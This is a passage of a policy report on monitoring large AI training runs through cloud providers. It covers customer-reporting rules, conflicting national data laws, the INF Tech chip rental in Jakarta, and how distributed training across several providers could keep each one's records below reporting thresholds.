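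Operators in Europe already report other data to governments. Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, data centres with an IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for roughly 500 H100s, must report their energy and water use to a European database. The regulation treats each site's figures as commercially confidential, and the public sees only totals. This shows that a law covering 27 countries can include confidential reporting. But the data is much less sensitive than a customer list, and the confidentiality prevents outside researchers from comparing a site's reported figures with what they see in satellite photographs.

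Most privacy objections concern individuals. In a joint letter with ten other trade bodies, CCIA (2024) warned that foreign customers would suspect American providers of collecting personal data for the police, and that this could endanger the arrangement that lets companies send personal data from the EU to the United States. CCIA's separate comments add that other governments could copy the rule and use it to find dissidents and journalists. BSA wanted providers to keep records for at most 90 days instead of two years, because a large store of identity documents attracts thieves.

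A high threshold would exclude most of these people from the scheme, since dissidents, for example, are not renting 10,000 H100s. The scheme would still cover the directors and beneficial owners of large customers, whose home addresses and identity documents would need protection. It may also conflict with European privacy law. A threshold would reduce that conflict but would not settle whose law applies.

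As another way to limit the damage, the joint letter suggested requiring training reports only on customers from "countries of concern". This would suit a government that wants to enforce export controls, and it would spare allies such as France. But it would be nearly useless to a safety regulator, because most companies able to train the leading models are American.

### The risk of reporting the wrong customer

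Under the proposal, providers would have had to certify that each report was "true, correct, and complete", and correct any error within 15 days of discovering it. They would also have had to report training runs that they did not know about but should have. The proposed definition of "knowledge" included awareness that a run was highly probable, and a regulator could infer that awareness if a provider had deliberately avoided finding out. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Deliberate violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

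The prison term caused alarm, and BSA asked the government to drop criminal penalties. The proposal reserved those for wilful violations, so an honest mistake would not have sent anyone to prison. Civil penalties were a more realistic worry, because providers could not easily tell which models counted. The definition covered any model that could help with hacking, disinformation or "social engineering" (tricking people into giving up passwords and the like) and that met technical conditions to be set later. BSA replied that providers normally have no way of knowing whether a customer's model could help with such activities.

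False alarms would be common even with good detection. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, of whom 20 are training reportable models, and its software classifies 95% of customers correctly. The provider would report 19 of the 20, along with 49 customers who had done nothing reportable. Almost three-quarters of its reports would be wrong, and those wrongly reported customers would have reason to complain or leave.

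Two changes to the rule would remove most of the risk. A threshold in chip-hours would let the provider report how much compute a customer had used, based on billing records, without judging the model or accusing the customer of anything. Legal protection for mistakes made in good faith would cover the remaining errors.

### A law against telling the government

For American providers, the most serious legal obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, which generally prohibits companies that store or process data for others from giving customer records to the US government without legal process. In its comments, BSA matched each part of the proposed training report to the Act. Officials need a subpoena for the customer's name, address and payment details, a court order for other records, which would probably include the size and dates of a job, and a warrant for the content of communications.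 Under the proposal, providers would have sent the report to the Commerce Department without being asked, and without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, also found that the proposed rule conflicted with federal law, although the Bureau had written that it conflicted with no federal rules.

The Act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so a provider could ask for consent in its contract with anyone who rents above the threshold, but a court might not accept consent that the government had in effect required. The Act also allows providers to give records other than content to "any person other than a governmental entity". The Act itself might therefore allow a provider to report to a private joint body while forbidding it to report to the Commerce Department.

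BSA proposed requiring the customer to report to the government, with the provider checking only that it had done so. This avoids the Act, because the provider discloses nothing, and it solves the problem of missing information, because the customer knows what it is training. But the provider would no longer independently confirm the customer's figures, which is the main reason for involving a provider. It could still provide some confirmation if, with the customer's consent, it compared the declared figure with the bill and told the government whether they roughly matched.

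CCIA also argued that the emergency-powers law did not give the Commerce Department enough authority for the rule. The law covers transactions involving foreigners, but the rule would in practice have required data on Americans too. The law also exempts the flow of information across borders, which CCIA thought the rule would regulate indirectly.

Competition law complicates information sharing between providers. Companies that swap details of their customers and volumes risk accusations of dividing up the market, and a shared list of customers to refuse can look like a boycott. Providers can largely avoid this problem by reporting separately to a public authority, because no competitor sees the reports. But an international scheme would need something like a common blacklist, which would still raise the problem.

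An earlier attempt to write rules under the 2021 order had stalled amid resistance from industry. Akin Gump expected the later proposal to become a final rule, and Allison and Triolo thought complaints were unlikely to stop it. Those forecasts appear to have been wrong. The withdrawal of the 2023 order ended the mandate for training reports and for checks by foreign resellers, and in June 2026 members of Congress were still describing rented chips as a gap in export controls.

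US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would change the law so that cloud providers could voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), citing the bill's text, instead describes compulsory know-your-customer rules. The two accounts are compatible if the bill makes the checks compulsory and the reports voluntary.

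The bill's sponsors say that existing law prevents companies from disclosing customer content or records to the government, so they have largely accepted the industry's reading of the Stored Communications Act, at least for ordinary cases. If providers need a new law before they can voluntarily report a suspicious customer, a regulation that forces them to report large customers with no sign of misuse has even less legal support. A sponsor's opinion is not a court ruling, but few company lawyers would advise ignoring it. The reported change would cover only suspected misuse by adversaries, so an ordinary large run by an American or French developer would still go unreported.

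### A dilemma for two providers

Several companies and trade bodies feared that customers would move to competitors without these duties. Amazon Web Services argued that the Commerce Department's proposed rule risked "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers", as Friedman reported in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (2024). BSA made a similar point about delays, since a customer who has to wait for an identity check may choose a foreign provider that opens the account at once. These predictions came from interested parties, and nobody could test them because no final rule was in force. The reasoning is still sound, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

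Take two providers, A and B, in the same country. Each earns $100 million a year from large AI customers. Checks cost a provider $5 million. If only one provider checks, customers worth $20 million move to the other. And as long as either provider does no checks, a dangerous customer can rent from it and eventually cause a scandal. On average this costs *each* provider $15 million a year, since the public and the regulators blame the whole industry. In millions of dollars, the results are:

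| | B checks | B does not check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A checks** | A 95, B 95 | A 60, B 105 |
| **A does not check** | A 105, B 60 | A 85, B 85 |

Both providers would rather earn 95 each than 85. But if B checks, A earns 105 by not checking and 95 by checking. If B does not check, A earns 85 by not checking and 60 by checking. Not checking is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so they end up with 85 each. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A provider in this position can sincerely want checks for everyone and still refuse to go first.

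A legal duty on both providers can solve the problem if the penalty is large enough. When B obeys, A gains $10 million by disobeying. Suppose the regulator applies the 2024 proposal's maximum fine, twice the value of the transaction, to the $20 million of business A attracted. The fine would be $40 million, so A would expect to lose money by disobeying if the chance of detection were above one in four.

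A national duty to check customers can leave A and B worse off than having no checks if a third provider, C, operates in a country without the duty. A and B both check as the law requires, and each loses $10 million of business to C. The dangerous customer also moves to C, so the scandal still happens. A and B now earn 100 − 5 − 10 − 15 = $70 million each, compared with $85 million with no checks. Even if no honest customer left, they would earn only $80 million each. Under these assumptions, a company can consistently oppose a national rule and support an international one. BSA took roughly that position when it asked the US government to develop an international framework for reporting. Asking for a worldwide agreement first is also a good way to delay a national rule.

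The result depends on whether C has enough chips. If C cannot supply 10,000 H100s, the dangerous customer cannot move there, and a national duty gives A and B the full 95. The companies' warning is therefore more convincing for small accounts, where a customer can switch in minutes, than for very large jobs, which few providers can host. The warning also becomes more serious as providers outside the United States grow. The proposal did not count a foreign subsidiary of an American company as an American provider, so a customer might in some cases have escaped the duty by moving to another branch of the same business.

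### The promises of September 2026

In 2026 the large companies did accept some outside scrutiny. On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies agreed on voluntary standards at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports three main commitments. Independent auditors will assess whether the companies' AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies will try to keep their AI tools from hacking into or accessing other systems in unintended ways. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the companies would also develop "robust internal controls" for their systems.

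All three concern the companies' own AI. A company that lets an auditor examine its model reveals its own secrets, on terms it helped negotiate. If Google reported on its cloud customers, it would reveal their secrets, might violate the Stored Communications Act, and could lose those customers to other providers. That companies signed the accord is therefore weak evidence that providers would accept customer checks.

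The accord could be more useful where customer checks work worst, which is when a developer trains on its own chips and has no outside provider. An auditor inside Google or Meta might be able to compare the company's account of a training run with its usage logs. But the reported commitments don't include this comparison, because they cover how the finished systems behave rather than how much compute went into them.

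## Whose law applies when the customer, the operator and the machines are in different countries?

The US proposal of 2024 would have bound American companies, but not the Dutch provider in Johor. A government needs legal authority over a company to demand its records. For a data centre, that authority can be based on the building's location, the nationality of the company that runs it, the origin of the chips or the nationality of the customer. These may give authority to four different governments.

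### Overlapping claims to one building

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the principles of international law behind most of these claims. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its soil or has substantial effects there, so Malaysia can make rules for every machine in Johor. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so the Netherlands can regulate the Dutch provider, Japan the operator and India the laboratory. The US government's claim, based on the origin of the chips, is more contested and relies mainly on its power to stop further deliveries.

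Jurisdiction based on a company's nationality can cover many data centres abroad. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, existing or planned, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies ran only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment and 56% of investment in projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies' projects accounted for 5% of total investment, probably an underestimate because few Chinese projects publish details. All these shares are rough estimates, since the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total.

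A government with a lawful claim to a record may still not get it, because that also depends on its means of enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements with other governments. Two lawful claims can also conflict, as they did in a Canadian case. In April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to give police the customer details and connection data for four internet addresses. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, the data was on servers in France, Britain and Australia.

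The French parent company objected that it did not operate in Canada and that a French *blocking statute*, a law against giving certain information to foreign authorities, barred it from complying. The French government confirmed that the statute applied and offered to speed up a request under the two countries' *mutual legal assistance treaty*, which lets each government obtain evidence with the help of the other's authorities. The judge upheld the order anyway, finding that the company had a "virtual presence" in Canada and ran little risk of prosecution in France. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critique by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, calls the decision "deeply flawed", partly because the treaty offered a lawful route to the same data. It reports that an appeal is under way.

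The police had asked for the customer's identity and some data about use, but no content. A compute report would contain much the same information. Canada and France could not avoid a clash even with a treaty in force between them, so providers have good reason to expect worse between countries that have none. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) concludes from the case that European headquarters and European storage do not put data beyond the reach of foreign courts. Such orders may become more common, since a Canadian bill would let courts authorise the police to request subscriber information directly from foreign platforms, according to Geist (2026).

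### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and health, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules kept out of China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes the deal. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, an American maker of AI servers. Aivres sold 32 racks, each with 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat bought them only after Aivres had found it a customer, INF Tech. By October 2025 Indosat had the chips running or ready in Jakarta.

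PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* says the servers went on to China, but this looks like a mistake. The Journal's own summary line, in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), places the chips in Indonesia. The location matters because sending the racks to China would have required a US licence, while renting them out in Jakarta did not.

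The last column of this table applies the general principles of jurisdiction to the deal. It does not report a court's ruling.

| Party | Country | Part in the deal | Records it would hold | Government that could demand them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | United States | Designed and sold the chips | The sale to Aivres and its checks on Aivres | United States |
| Aivres | United States; a blacklisted Chinese company, Inspur, owns a third of its parent | Built the servers and found the customer | The sale to Indosat and contacts with INF Tech | United States |
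| Indosat | Indonesia, with Qatari and Hong Kong shareholders | Owned and ran the racks, and rented them out | The rental contract, bills and chip-hours | Indonesia |
| INF Tech | China | Signed the contract and used the chips | What it trained, and on what data | China |
| Fudan University | China | Reportedly sent representatives to the negotiations | Any papers from the negotiations | China |
| Qi Yuan, founder of INF Tech | American citizen who heads an institute at Fudan | Founded the customer | His own papers | China; in principle also the United States, whose courts can subpoena citizens abroad |

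Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US export rules. Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan were not on the US export blacklist. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have let officials examine the buyers of chips as well as the exporters, but PC Gamer reports that the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

The US government had the strongest interest in INF Tech's work. It could get the sales papers from Nvidia and Aivres but not the more useful records of how many hours of computing INF Tech used, for which it would have had to ask Indonesia. Indonesia's government could demand those records from Indosat but had no obvious reason to. Indosat's chief executive said that every foreign customer, American or Chinese, "goes through the same regulation". The Chinese government could question INF Tech but had no evident offence to investigate,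 since buying and selling the restricted chips was not illegal in China when the Taipei Times (2024) reported on the trade.

The deal was large enough to matter to a monitor. A Blackwell chip in these racks can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips ran at 40% of that rate, INF Tech could have used 10²⁵ FLOP in about 50 days. Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, with a threshold at that level, would have required Indosat to establish who owned and controlled INF Tech before INF Tech reached the threshold.

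Rules based on a buyer's nationality can easily miss a customer that rents chips instead of buying them. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (Freifeld, 2026, *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*). INF Tech had bought no chips, so a ban on shipments to Chinese buyers would probably not have stopped it. The department did not announce rules aimed at data centres that rent to companies based in China until November.

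### Four laws that pull against each other

If a US agency required the Dutch provider to report the Indian laboratory's name, its directors and owners, and its 6.9 million chip-hours, European law would govern the provider's answer. The obstacles would be different if the provider were American and the agency Dutch.

The US *CLOUD Act* of 2018 requires cloud and communications providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Congress passed it after American investigators had trouble getting data that American companies held abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes it as a law that follows the provider rather than the data. But the act only extends existing subpoenas, court orders and warrants to data abroad. An investigator can use it to get one customer's name and bills, but requiring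 providers to report every large customer routinely would need another law.

The CLOUD Act does not stop an American provider from reporting to a foreign government either. The Stored Communications Act, which it amended, limits when providers can volunteer customer records to American federal and state bodies, but not to foreign governments. An American provider could therefore give the Dutch government the laboratory's name and chip-hours without breaking either law.

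Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a foreign court or authority enforce an order for personal data in the EU only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The regulation's other grounds for sending data abroad still apply, including important reasons of public interest recognised by EU or national law. The GDPR protects people of any nationality, so it would cover the laboratory's Indian directors because a Dutch company holds their data. It would not cover the laboratory itself, because a company's name and its use of chips are not personal data.

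Since September 2025, Article 32 of the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from getting *non-personal* data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. As under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable if it is based on an international agreement. Where there is no agreement and obeying would risk such a conflict, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, for example by linking it to particular suspects, and lets a court review the provider's objections. A report on every customer above a compute threshold would fail the specificity condition, because it concerns no suspected offence.

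Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is broader and covers all kinds of records. Organisations and individuals in China may not give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. A serious breach can cost a company up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). The article binds an American provider's Chinese branch as much as it binds Alibaba. It does not cover Indosat's bills, because Indosat keeps them outside China.

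| Provision | Does it block a report of the customer's name? | Does it block a report of compute use? | What is unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLOUD Act | No | No | How far US courts would excuse a provider from an order that breaks foreign law |
| GDPR, Article 48 | Not a company's name. It can block the names of directors and beneficial owners | No | Whether a standing reporting rule counts as a "decision" of a foreign authority, and whether AI safety is a sufficient public interest |
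| Data Act, Article 32 | Possibly, for a company's name | Possibly | Whether a customer's name and chip-hours are protected trade secrets, and whether a standing rule counts as a "decision" |
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Yes, without approval, if the record is in China | Yes, on the same condition | Whether a foreign safety regulator or a joint body counts as a law-enforcement body |

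Many of these obstacles would disappear if governments signed an agreement. Article 48 and Article 32 both accept orders based on one, and the Chinese authorities can approve requests under a treaty. These laws mainly prevent one government from taking the records without the other's consent. A narrow report would also help, because Article 48 would barely apply if the provider sent only the company's name and its chip-hours and kept the directors' home addresses in its own files.

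Courts could still strike down an agreement between the EU and the United States. Heim and colleagues point out that the European Court of Justice overturned two earlier arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. They add that customers might distrust the United States because its government used foreign-intelligence powers in 2022 to order access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and China because a 2017 law obliges companies to help the intelligence services on request.

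### Ways around the conflict, tested on real customers

Under the arrangement that Heim and colleagues suggest for allies, Amazon would report a large French customer to the French authorities, which would share some of the information with the US government. This suits European law quite well, because a French authority is not a foreign one under Article 48 and a treaty could cover what France passes on. But the US government would receive records from France that it could normally get from Amazon only with legal process, and American privacy groups would probably object.

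The same solution fails in the INF Tech case. Indosat would report INF Tech to the Chinese government, which could already question the company at home. The US government would learn nothing unless China chose to pass the report on. Front companies cause a similar problem among friendlier states. If the Dubai firm signs for the Indian laboratory, the report goes to the United Arab Emirates, and India finds out only if someone has traced the firm's real client. The solution therefore works only between allies, and only if the rule applies to the beneficial owner and the actual user of the machines.

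The CLOUD Act also lets the US government sign agreements under which each side's investigators can send orders directly to the other side's providers. Britain and Australia were the first partners. These agreements remove much of the conflict, because each country lifts its legal barriers for orders that meet the agreed conditions. But the orders must concern serious crime and identify a particular person, account or device. Investigators could therefore use an agreement to pursue a suspected sanctions-breaker, but not to collect routine reports on large customers, because renting 10,000 chips is not a crime.

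Governments could write a similar agreement for compute records, in which crossing a threshold, rather than a suspected crime, would trigger disclosure. To qualify for the existing agreements, a country must satisfy the US government that its law strongly protects privacy and civil liberties. China is very unlikely to meet that condition, and some countries that host data centres might not either. Bilateral agreements are therefore another solution for allies, and dozens would be needed to cover the host countries, providers and customers in chains like the one in Johor.

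Governments that trust each other less might accept a joint body that receives only totals. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) proposed a national version of this for computing below the threshold. Every six months, American providers would tell the US Commerce Department how much compute customers in each region had contracted. A sudden rise in Chinese use could be a sign that developers were splitting large jobs to avoid reports. Totals contain no names, so they raise few problems under the GDPR, and sums over hundreds of customers seem unlikely to reveal trade secrets.

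A total is less anonymous when it covers few customers. If INF Tech were the only large Chinese customer in Indonesia, a line in the report for Chinese use of Indonesian data centres would essentially show INF Tech's own use. The body could leave out lines with fewer than five customers, for example, but many small host countries would then disappear from the report. In large markets, a single training run would be far too small to stand out in the total. A run on 16,000 H100s would occupy less than 0.1% of the world's AI compute. Rivals could exchange totals to follow general trends, but not to check each other's promises about a particular run.

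Privacy-preserving record formats would reveal less about each customer. Heim and Egan mention *private set intersection*, a method that lets two providers find out which customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. In a common version, each provider scrambles its customers' registration numbers with a secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a customer on both lists has the same final code on each.

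This would keep most customers' names from crossing a border. But a regulator who wants to act on a match needs to know who the customer is, and then the blocking laws apply again. A dishonest provider can also leave a customer off its list. With confidential computing, as Heim and colleagues argue, governments could not force a provider to hand over code and data that it cannot read. But the provider would still know the customer's name and bill, which are the records in dispute.

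These formats could work between rivals as well as allies if each side had another way to check that the lists were complete. Between allies, they may make an agreement easier for a willing government to defend at home, since most customers' names would never leave the provider.

### What host countries stand to gain or lose

Whichever route governments choose, they need the host country's cooperation, because only the host can lawfully send inspectors into the data centre. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins expect states with AI compute on their territory to be better able to impose their rules on AI systems than states without it. A host that lets a foreign body collect the records gives up part of that advantage.

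It may also put investment at risk. The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026) reports that a category of investment made up largely of data centres brought Indonesia 195.7 trillion rupiah ($10.7 billion) from January to September 2026, or 12.7% of all investment in the country. The government wants to expand data centre capacity from 580 MW to 1.3 GW and is courting Nvidia to help pay for it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt eyes Nvidia investment to increase data center capacity* (2026).

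Indosat, which rented the racks to INF Tech, has since announced Zankore, a platform with a target of 1 gigawatt and customers across the Asia-Pacific region. The first 200 MW or so are due in the first half of 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026). If Indonesia had to report large foreign customers and a neighbour did not, some of that business could go to the neighbour. Heim and colleagues fear that some states will deliberately offer light oversight to attract investment, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes.

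Indonesia's communications minister presented Zankore as part of a "sovereign AI infrastructure", but its lead investor, Ooredoo, is Qatari, its chips are American and its network equipment comes from Nokia, a Finnish company. Host countries commonly depend on foreign companies in this way. ITPro describes a study of compute sovereignty whose strictest test is whether a country has data centres on its territory run by domestic cloud companies. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries pass. Other hosts have less control over their data centres than the word "sovereign" suggests, and may resent a monitoring scheme that sends even more information abroad. But they could benefit if the scheme also sent them the reports, since many probably know little about who is using the machines.

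The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. In June 2025, Malaysia's government was checking the press reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). If Malaysian data centres had been reporting their large customers to the government, officials could have started from their own records.

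Even a host country that wants to help may lack the staff or skill for an audit. In 2026 the FBI asked the Indonesian police to help trace Nvidia chips that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, had bought. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) cites an unnamed senior Indonesian official who said that officers had searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks but no chips. The next day, the police confirmed the FBI's request but said they had not yet carried out any search, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026).

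Counting racks and chips is the simplest kind of audit. To check a compute report, an inspector would also have to compare bills with usage logs and judge whether the provider had altered either. The participants in an agreement could fund training or supply a shared team of specialists, but the host country would then have to admit outsiders to buildings it regards as its own. If the host country relied on its own police instead, the other participants would have to accept findings they could not check.

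## What can anyone see of an AI job spread over several sites or providers?

Developers can divide a training run among several sites or providers. An inspector who checked every bill and log in one data centre would see only the part of the run that happened there. Even if every provider kept honest records, someone would have to add up the parts to find the run's full size.

### Three providers, no report

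Suppose the Indian laboratory needs 10²⁵ FLOP for its next model. Instead of renting 10,000 H100s from the Dutch provider for 29 days, it gets a third of them from each of three providers for the same period. Each provider then has 2.3 million chip-hours on its books:

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Provider | Customer in its records | Period | FLOP | Share of the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
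| Dutch company in Johor | The Indian laboratory | 1–29 March | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| American reseller | The Dubai firm | 1–29 March | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Indonesian company in Jakarta | The laboratory's Singaporean subsidiary | 1–29 March | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Total, which no provider has | | | 10²⁵ | 100% |

All three providers have counted correctly, but none has counted enough to reach the reporting threshold of 10²⁵, or even the 50% mark at which Egan and Heim suggested a first warning. The laboratory may have split the job because no provider had 10,000 chips free. But a customer could also split a job to stay below a threshold, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls *compute structuring*.

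Lowering the reporting threshold would help only in part, and it would bring in many more harmless customers. If providers had to report every customer who used at least 10²⁴ FLOP, a 10²⁵ FLOP job could escape reporting entirely only if it were split among more than ten providers. But in the example, officials would receive three reports of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP under three different names, and someone would still have to notice that they belonged to the same job.

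### What it takes to add up the parts

The providers would first need a common way to identify customers, such as a company registration number, because names vary in spelling and translation. The records would also need to show who owns each customer, because three different companies signed the contracts. A company register would probably connect the Singaporean subsidiary to the laboratory. The Dubai firm would be harder to connect because it may have different owners and only be acting for the laboratory, so the reseller would also have to record the actual user.

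Start and end dates also matter, because three rentals in the same month are more likely to be one job than three spread over two years. But a bank running three unrelated projects in one month would produce the same total without training a large model.

Parallel national rules would not supply this information. If the Netherlands, the United States and Indonesia all passed the same law, with a threshold of 10²⁴, and enforced it perfectly, each government would receive one report and none would see the full 10²⁵. Governments would also need a rule for sharing and matching reports, which no country can make alone. Matching requires identity and ownership records, which the blocking laws in Europe and China can keep from foreign governments unless there is an agreement.

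If governments extended the arrangement that Heim and colleagues suggest for allies, and sent every report to the actual user's home country, India would receive all three reports and could add them up without an international database. The other three governments would still have to agree to this. Private set intersection, which compares customer lists without revealing them, would find no match here because it relies on registration numbers, and the three companies have different ones.

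Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also considers customer checks technically simple within one provider but hard to coordinate between several. BSA's idea that the customer should report would avoid most of this coordination. The developer knows the size of the whole job, so it could declare it and name its providers, and each provider would confirm its own share. A developer that declared nothing would escape the rule unless someone also matched records across providers.

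### How distant chips came to train one model

Until a few years ago, it made little sense to divide a large training run among distant sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips normally update one another several times a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long these updates would take over the internet for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts). At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange of updates would take about 8 days. The run needs some 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years. At 5 gigabits a second, which is realistic between data centres, it would still take about 64 years.

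In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs far fewer exchanges. Every site has its own copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for up to 500 steps without contacting the others. It then sends the difference between its copy and the version it started from. For each parameter, a coordinator averages these differences over all *M* sites:

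average change = (1/*M*) × sum over the sites of (starting value − value at that site)

If a parameter starts at 0.50 and three sites finish at 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48, it has fallen by 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, an average of 0.04. In the simplest version, the shared value becomes 0.46 and every site continues from there. In practice, the coordinator also moves the value partly in the direction of earlier updates, which gives a better model than plain averaging.

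Exchanging data only once every 500 steps cuts the 64 years to about 47 days. Developers can reduce the traffic further by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes, and they can keep the chips working while the data travels.

Splitting a training job across sites makes it less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. It extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. By the same rule, the laboratory's three sites would need about a quarter more. This would be expensive, but a developer with a strong reason to divide the job could afford it.

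Newer versions may carry a smaller penalty. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google researchers published in April 2026, describes a version in which the sites no longer wait for one another. The coordinator goes ahead once a minimum number of them have reported, and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. The paper reports models about as good as those from standard training.

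The researchers mainly wanted to cope with broken hardware. They simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. When the chips ran as one closely connected group, they did useful work only 40% of the time, even if the group could drop failed machines and carry on. When they were divided into 16 groups, the figure rose to 86%. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, so these percentages depend on the simulation. Still, they give developers a good engineering reason to divide very large runs, even within one building, so a regulator could not treat division as a sign of evasion.

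### Linked campuses and networks of volunteers

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training run that policy debates often confuse. In *distributed training*, one organisation coordinates machines at several distant sites. In *decentralised training*, many people or companies contribute machines and no single organisation is in charge, although real projects have so far kept some functions centralised.

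| Run | Model size | Where it ran | Connection | Reported efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 12 billion parameters | Four US regions, one company | 2–5 gigabits a second | Test results equal to conventional training |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 approved contributors at a time, 112 H100s | Internet | Chips at work 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 contributors at a time, open to anyone | Internet, 110 megabits a second for uploads | Chips at work 94.5% of the time |

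Google DeepMind (2026) says the speed of its links is fairly easy to achieve with existing connections between data centres. A model of 12 billion parameters is small, but companies have also divided much larger runs. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among the models trained across several data centres, though the developers have not published the distances between them. A major reason for dividing runs is that enough electricity for the largest ones is hard to find in one place. *multicluster training*, a collection of technical notes, quotes Mark Russinovich of Microsoft as saying that going across data centres "might be the only feasible way" in some cases. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites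 first.

A company that links its own campuses can easily add up the whole job, because it planned the run and owns the logs. Governments have more trouble if the campuses are in different countries, because each host country can demand only the records from its own territory. They also have to decide what counts as one cluster. According to Ansari, the reporting duty in the 2023 US executive order concerned clusters with connections above 100 gigabits a second. Google's four regions used links 20 to 50 times slower, so they would count as four separate clusters under a test like this.

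In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest training run so far on a volunteer network. Each contributor supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates. An automatic validator tested the updates and selected which to include. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023. It did worse on some other tests. The researchers caution that the models differed in their training data and methods, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much training over the network reduced performance.

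Anyone could watch this run, because the contributors coordinated through a public blockchain. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participating accounts, with an average of 16.9 contributing at any one time. They could not say exactly how many people or companies were behind the accounts, because an account can change hands. A regulator would have seen a large job without knowing who was doing it, whereas in a rented data centre the customer is usually known and the job is hard to see.

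The regulator could have started with the run's central functions. A known company organised the run, and contributors exchanged their updates through the storage service of Cloudflare, an American internet company. Kryś and colleagues worry about a future network with no central functions, because nobody could stop a run or be held responsible for it. In mid-2025 they knew of no training system like that.

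These networks are still small. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each *token* (a word or part of a word) of training text. Covenant-72B used 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

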